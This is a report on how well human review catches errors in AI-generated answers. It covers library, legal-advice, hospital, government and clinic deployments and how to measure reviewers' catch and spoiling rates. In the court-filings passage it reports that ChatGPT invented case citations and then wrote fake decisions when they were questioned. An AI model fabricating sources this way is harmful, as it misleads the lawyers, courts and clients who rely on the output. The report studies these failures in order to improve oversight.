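The choice of which answers people review can matter a lot, as the invented library chatbot, system A, illustrates. It got 15 of 100 questions wrong, and a confidence threshold would have flagged 27 questions, including 12 of those 15. Suppose a librarian corrects half of the wrong answers they review and spoils 10% of the correct ones. Reviewing all 100 answers would leave an average of 16 wrong, one more than with no review. Reviewing only the 27 flagged answers would leave an average of 10.5 wrong.

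| Answers the librarian reviews | Errors caught | Correct answers spoiled | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| All 100 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 16 |
| The 27 doubtful ones | 6 | 1.5 | 10.5 |

Reviewing every answer takes nearly four times as much work as selective review and leaves more errors than no review. The advantage of selective review depends on the confidence score. If system A's errors were equally common at every confidence level, choosing the low-confidence answers for review wouldn't help.

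Selective review gave a smaller gain in Agarwal's experiment, where accepting GPT-4o's confident estimates and leaving the rest to people raised accuracy from 73.3% to 74.9%. Overall accuracy was almost as high (74.7%) when people judged the doubtful statements without seeing GPT-4o's estimates. In earlier work with radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar likewise concluded that the best design usually gives a case either to a person or to AI, and rarely to a person with AI assistance.

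Even this gain may nearly disappear with newer models. Agarwal and colleagues used their participants' responses to calculate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would send far fewer statements to people and would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's. It also applies to untrained people judging statements based on Wikipedia, and specialists might contribute more.

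Reviewers' accuracy also changes over time. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, reviewers' accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference on the doubtful sentences, and showing the AI system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than having no help. Sending reviewers the doubtful sentences still worked, and overall accuracy was 90.3%.

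A service that relies on reviewers would therefore need to measure again how often they catch wrong answers and spoil right ones after its model or staff changes. It could do this by mixing answers it already knows to be right or wrong into the reviewers' normal work, much as researchers mixed test questions into librarians' work in the covert tests of libraries.

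## Human review in working services

Few services where people check AI answers have published their accuracy with and without that checking. The best evidence comes from clinics in Kenya that reversed the roles and had an AI system check clinicians' work. Clinicians who had the system made fewer errors, but a later randomized trial found no significant effect on how often treatment failed.

Curation can mean four different arrangements, which differ in cost and in how they fail.

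| Arrangement | Example | Published results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person approves each AI answer | Advice charities in Britain | Approval rates and speed |
| A person approves a bank of answers in advance | An eye hospital in India | Approval rates over time |
| A person selects the sources the AI may use | Health and government chatbots | Wrong answers and non-answers |
| The AI checks a person's work | Clinics in Kenya | Clinicians' errors and patients' outcomes |

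### Approving each answer

Trainee advisers at Citizens Advice, a charity network in England and Wales, used to message a supervisor when a client's problem was too hard. Some now ask Caddy, an AI assistant that searches government and Citizens Advice guidance and drafts a reply. A supervisor approves, edits or rejects the draft before the adviser uses it. According to Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice*, supervisors approved 80% of the drafts in a pilot at six offices, and response times fell from 10 minutes to 4. *Caddy*, a project page by the UK government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and its partners, reports that advisers with the tool were 1.5 times more likely to resolve a client's issue.

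Neither gives the accuracy of the answers after review, and it can't be worked out from the approval rate. If supervisors approved 80 of 100 drafts, it could be that 80 were right and they stopped all 20 wrong ones. It could also be that only 70 were right and they stopped 20 of the 30 wrong ones, leaving one in eight approved answers false.

The same problem affects Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*, which describes a British debt charity's pilots of AI-drafted letters to clients. Of more than 500 letters, over 45% were ready to send unchanged, and a further 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. These figures measure how much work the drafts saved. An adviser who spoke to the client can at least check the letter from memory, which is probably easier than checking a reply about an unfamiliar rule.

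*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes reviewers' work more fully. At an eye hospital in Bangalore, 318 cataract patients and companions sent 1,992 messages to a chatbot over 24 weeks. It replied in about nine seconds and marked each answer as unverified. A doctor or patient coordinator later judged whether the answer was accurate and complete, and was supposed to send a correction if it wasn't. The verdict took 2 hours 40 minutes on average, which was too late for anyone who acted on the answer immediately.

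The experts approved about three-quarters of the answers and rejected 18%. Nearly half of the rejected answers were "I don't know", and most corrections added information. The researchers found hallucinations in only five cases and don't report how many of those the experts caught.

The experts' verdicts were also the only measure of accuracy, and the experts disagreed. One doctor approved the advice to wait 10 days after surgery before taking a head bath, and another changed it to two weeks. Without an independent answer key, nobody can tell whether the second doctor fixed an error or introduced one.

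### Invented citations in court filings and reports

Lawyers are responsible for what they file, so at least one professional should have reviewed any court filing that a lawyer drafted with AI. In 2023, a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a filing that cited at least six cases ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

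Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of such cases, which contained 2,334 in late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). Only the lawyers' cases are evidence about professional review, because people without a lawyer usually have nobody qualified to check their work.

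New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. If he is right, the fall doesn't show that lawyers have become better at checking.

According to Hicks, anyone can catch an invented case with a free citation search. Catching a real case that doesn't support the argument takes careful reading, and catching one that a later court overturned takes a specialised research tool. A lawyer who files an invented case therefore probably didn't look it up. Lawyers may miss a larger share of the subtler errors, which are also less likely to end up in the database.

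Published reports have contained invented citations too. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government after an academic found that it cited works that didn't exist. Both Deloitte and the department that published the report had a chance to check the citations.

These cases show that review can fail, but they don't show how often. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed, those that lawyers removed before filing, and every filing that was correct. 800 failures would be 8% of 10,000 AI-drafted filings, but 0.008% of 10 million. Nobody knows how many AI-drafted documents lawyers have filed, and nobody has counted the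 consultancy reports that were reviewed properly.

### Approving answers in advance

A service can also check an answer once and reuse it. If an expert spends 30 minutes checking an answer that 500 people will receive, the check takes less than four seconds of the expert's time per person, and nobody has to wait for it.

The Bangalore hospital did this alongside its checks of individual answers. A senior surgeon reviewed 290 of the experts' answers and approved 205 for the chatbot's reference material, about half of them after editing. The share of the chatbot's answers that the experts judged accurate and complete rose from 65.6% in the first four weeks to 84.6% in the last four.

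This is encouraging, but the hospital had no comparison group. Patients may have asked easier questions later, or the experts may have become less strict. Approval also didn't prevent contradictions. After the surgeon added the two-week advice about head baths to the collection, the chatbot told some patients 10 days, some two weeks, and some "10-14 days".

Human help lines used approved answers long before chatbots did. In GAO's 2004 test of Medicare's help line, most staff got one question wrong because they relied on one approved script and didn't open a second. A chatbot with a bank of approved answers could fail in the same way, by giving a correct answer to a slightly different question.

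Citizens Advice planned a bank of "100% accurate" answers that advisers could use without a supervisor, but hasn't published results for it. Very few studies have measured the same service with and without approved answers, and libraries and customer support departments have published little evidence of this kind.

### Choosing the sources

The evidence on restricting an AI system to selected sources is better. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, asked six chatbots 62 questions about cancer. Two could use only the website of Japan's National Cancer Center, two used Google results, and two had no source. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained invented names, unsupported claims or information that could cause medical harm.

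| Source | Model | Questions answered | Hallucinations, as a share of all 62 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer website | GPT-4 | 22 (35%) | 0% |
| Cancer website | GPT-3.5 | 30 (48%) | 3% |
| Google | GPT-4 | 30 (48%) | 13% |
| Google | GPT-3.5 | 50 (81%) | 23% |
| None | Both, on average | 62 (100%) | 39% |

The restricted GPT-4 chatbot gave no false answers but left 40 of the 62 questions unanswered. Under the loss formula for the library chatbot, the restricted chatbot would still be better than the chatbots with no source if a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a non-answer.

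The study's design partly explains the low response rate. The researchers chose half of the questions because the website didn't cover them, and the restricted chatbots correctly declined all of those. The GPT-4 version answered 71% of the 31 questions that the website did cover. A service whose sources cover most of its users' questions would therefore leave far fewer unanswered.

The 39% is also out of date, because current models search the web much better. Some of the researchers who graded the answers worked for the centre that runs the website. They might have been inclined to see its content as correct, though this could hardly explain a gap of 39 percentage points.

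GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It answers only from guidance on the government's website. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains that the team filters this content to favour authoritative, current pages. If the guidance covers only part of a question, the chatbot gives a partial answer.

According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and it now answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% refers only to questions it answers, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer, 9% get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12% get none. Answers take 10.7 seconds on average.

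The restriction applied throughout, so it can't explain the rise from 76% to 90%, which the team attributes to its own improvements and to better models. The team says the chatbot scores higher than popular AI assistants on questions about government, but gives no figures. Those figures would come closest to showing whether the restriction helps.

The chatbot may still use well-chosen sources incorrectly. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports that the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested the chatbot on tax questions and found it less reliable than the official figure of 90%, though the article gives no rate. The chatbot said that giving a house to a sister wouldn't lead to capital gains tax, but the tax rules generally treat such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax.

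### AI that checks clinicians' work

Most patients at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during each visit. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for advice the clinician could ignore, and red for a safety concern. The clinician had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing but still made every decision.

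*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where about half of the clinicians had an AI tool. Independent doctors looked for errors in the notes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 55% without it and 48% with it.

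When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. The doctors could judge only what the clinicians had written down, so part of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

A randomized trial has since tested the tool's effect on patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 52 of Penda's clinical officers the tool and left 51 without it. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result slightly favoured the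 tool but was not statistically significant, and it was compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The trial did confirm that the tool improved the notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group. The AI cost about four US cents per patient, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician writes, so even a real reduction in errors may have little effect on a 2% failure rate.

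The clinicians' response to red alerts probably limited the benefit too. A panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the AI's advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's decision unjustified in 716. These totals mean that clinicians wrongly disregarded some or all of the AI's sound advice in at least 439 cases.

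Having AI check a clinician's work has a clear advantage over the other arrangements because the clinician forms an opinion before seeing the AI's, which may reduce automation bias and takes no extra work. But it saves no labour, so a library that used AI to check its librarians' replies would still need all of them.

### Reviewers' workload and who takes the blame

Approving every answer before users see it soon becomes impractical as a service grows. In the larger pilot of GOV.UK Chat, people asked 23,838 questions. Approving the answers would have taken about 800 hours at two minutes each. The team instead scored a sample of 1,084 after users had received them. Scoring a sample is a good way to find faults in the system, but it doesn't protect users who have already received a wrong answer.

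At Citizens Advice, supervisors became a bottleneck, and some advisers asked if they could approve low-risk answers themselves. In Bangalore, the experts never verified the answers to a quarter of the questions about logistics, such as appointment times, but missed only about 1% of the medical ones. Many of the logistical questions arrived in a rush the day before surgery. Each logistical answer also applied to only one patient, so correcting it did not reduce the experts' future work.

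Wrong answers may be too rare to keep reviewers alert. Bangalore had five hallucinations in 24 weeks, fewer than one for each of its seven experts. Someone who approves hundreds of sound answers in a row has little reason to look closely at the next one, although none of these services measured whether attention declined.

The reviewer may still take the blame. In the United States, the lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for any errors in it, whichever tool produced them. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in an insurance dispute and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs. Smaller penalties are more typical. In October 2026, Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 587 American entries involving lawyers in Charlotin's database. Of these,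 158 included a payment, and the median payment was $3,000.

The threat of a penalty gives lawyers a reason to check, but some evidently still don't. It could also make reviewers too cautious, because a supervisor may be disciplined for approving a false answer but will probably never hear about deleting a correct one. No one reviews GOV.UK Chat's answers before users see them, and taxpayers remain responsible for following the tax rules even if the chatbot misinforms them.

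### Measuring whether review helps

None of the services that approve AI answers has published enough data to calculate how many errors its reviewers remove and how many they add. To find out, a service would need to save each AI draft and the final answer, and have someone outside the review team grade a random sample of both against an independent answer key.

| Measurement | Reason for it |
| --- | --- |
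| Wrong drafts that reviewers put right | Gives the catch rate |
| Correct drafts that reviewers made wrong | Gives the spoiling rate |
| Non-answers before and after review | Shows whether reviewers delete answers instead of correcting them |
| Share of answers that nobody reviewed | Shows how much of the service the reviewers really cover |
| Reviewers' time and users' wait | Gives the cost of any improvement |
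| Accuracy of the same staff without AI | Shows whether the service is better than the one it replaced |

The sample has to be large, because only wrong drafts count toward the catch rate. If the AI system is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 drafts will include about 50 wrong ones. A catch rate of 50% would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, the service would need to grade about 5,000 drafts for the same precision. Planting known errors among the drafts would reduce that number, but only errors that resemble the system's own would give a realistic catch rate.
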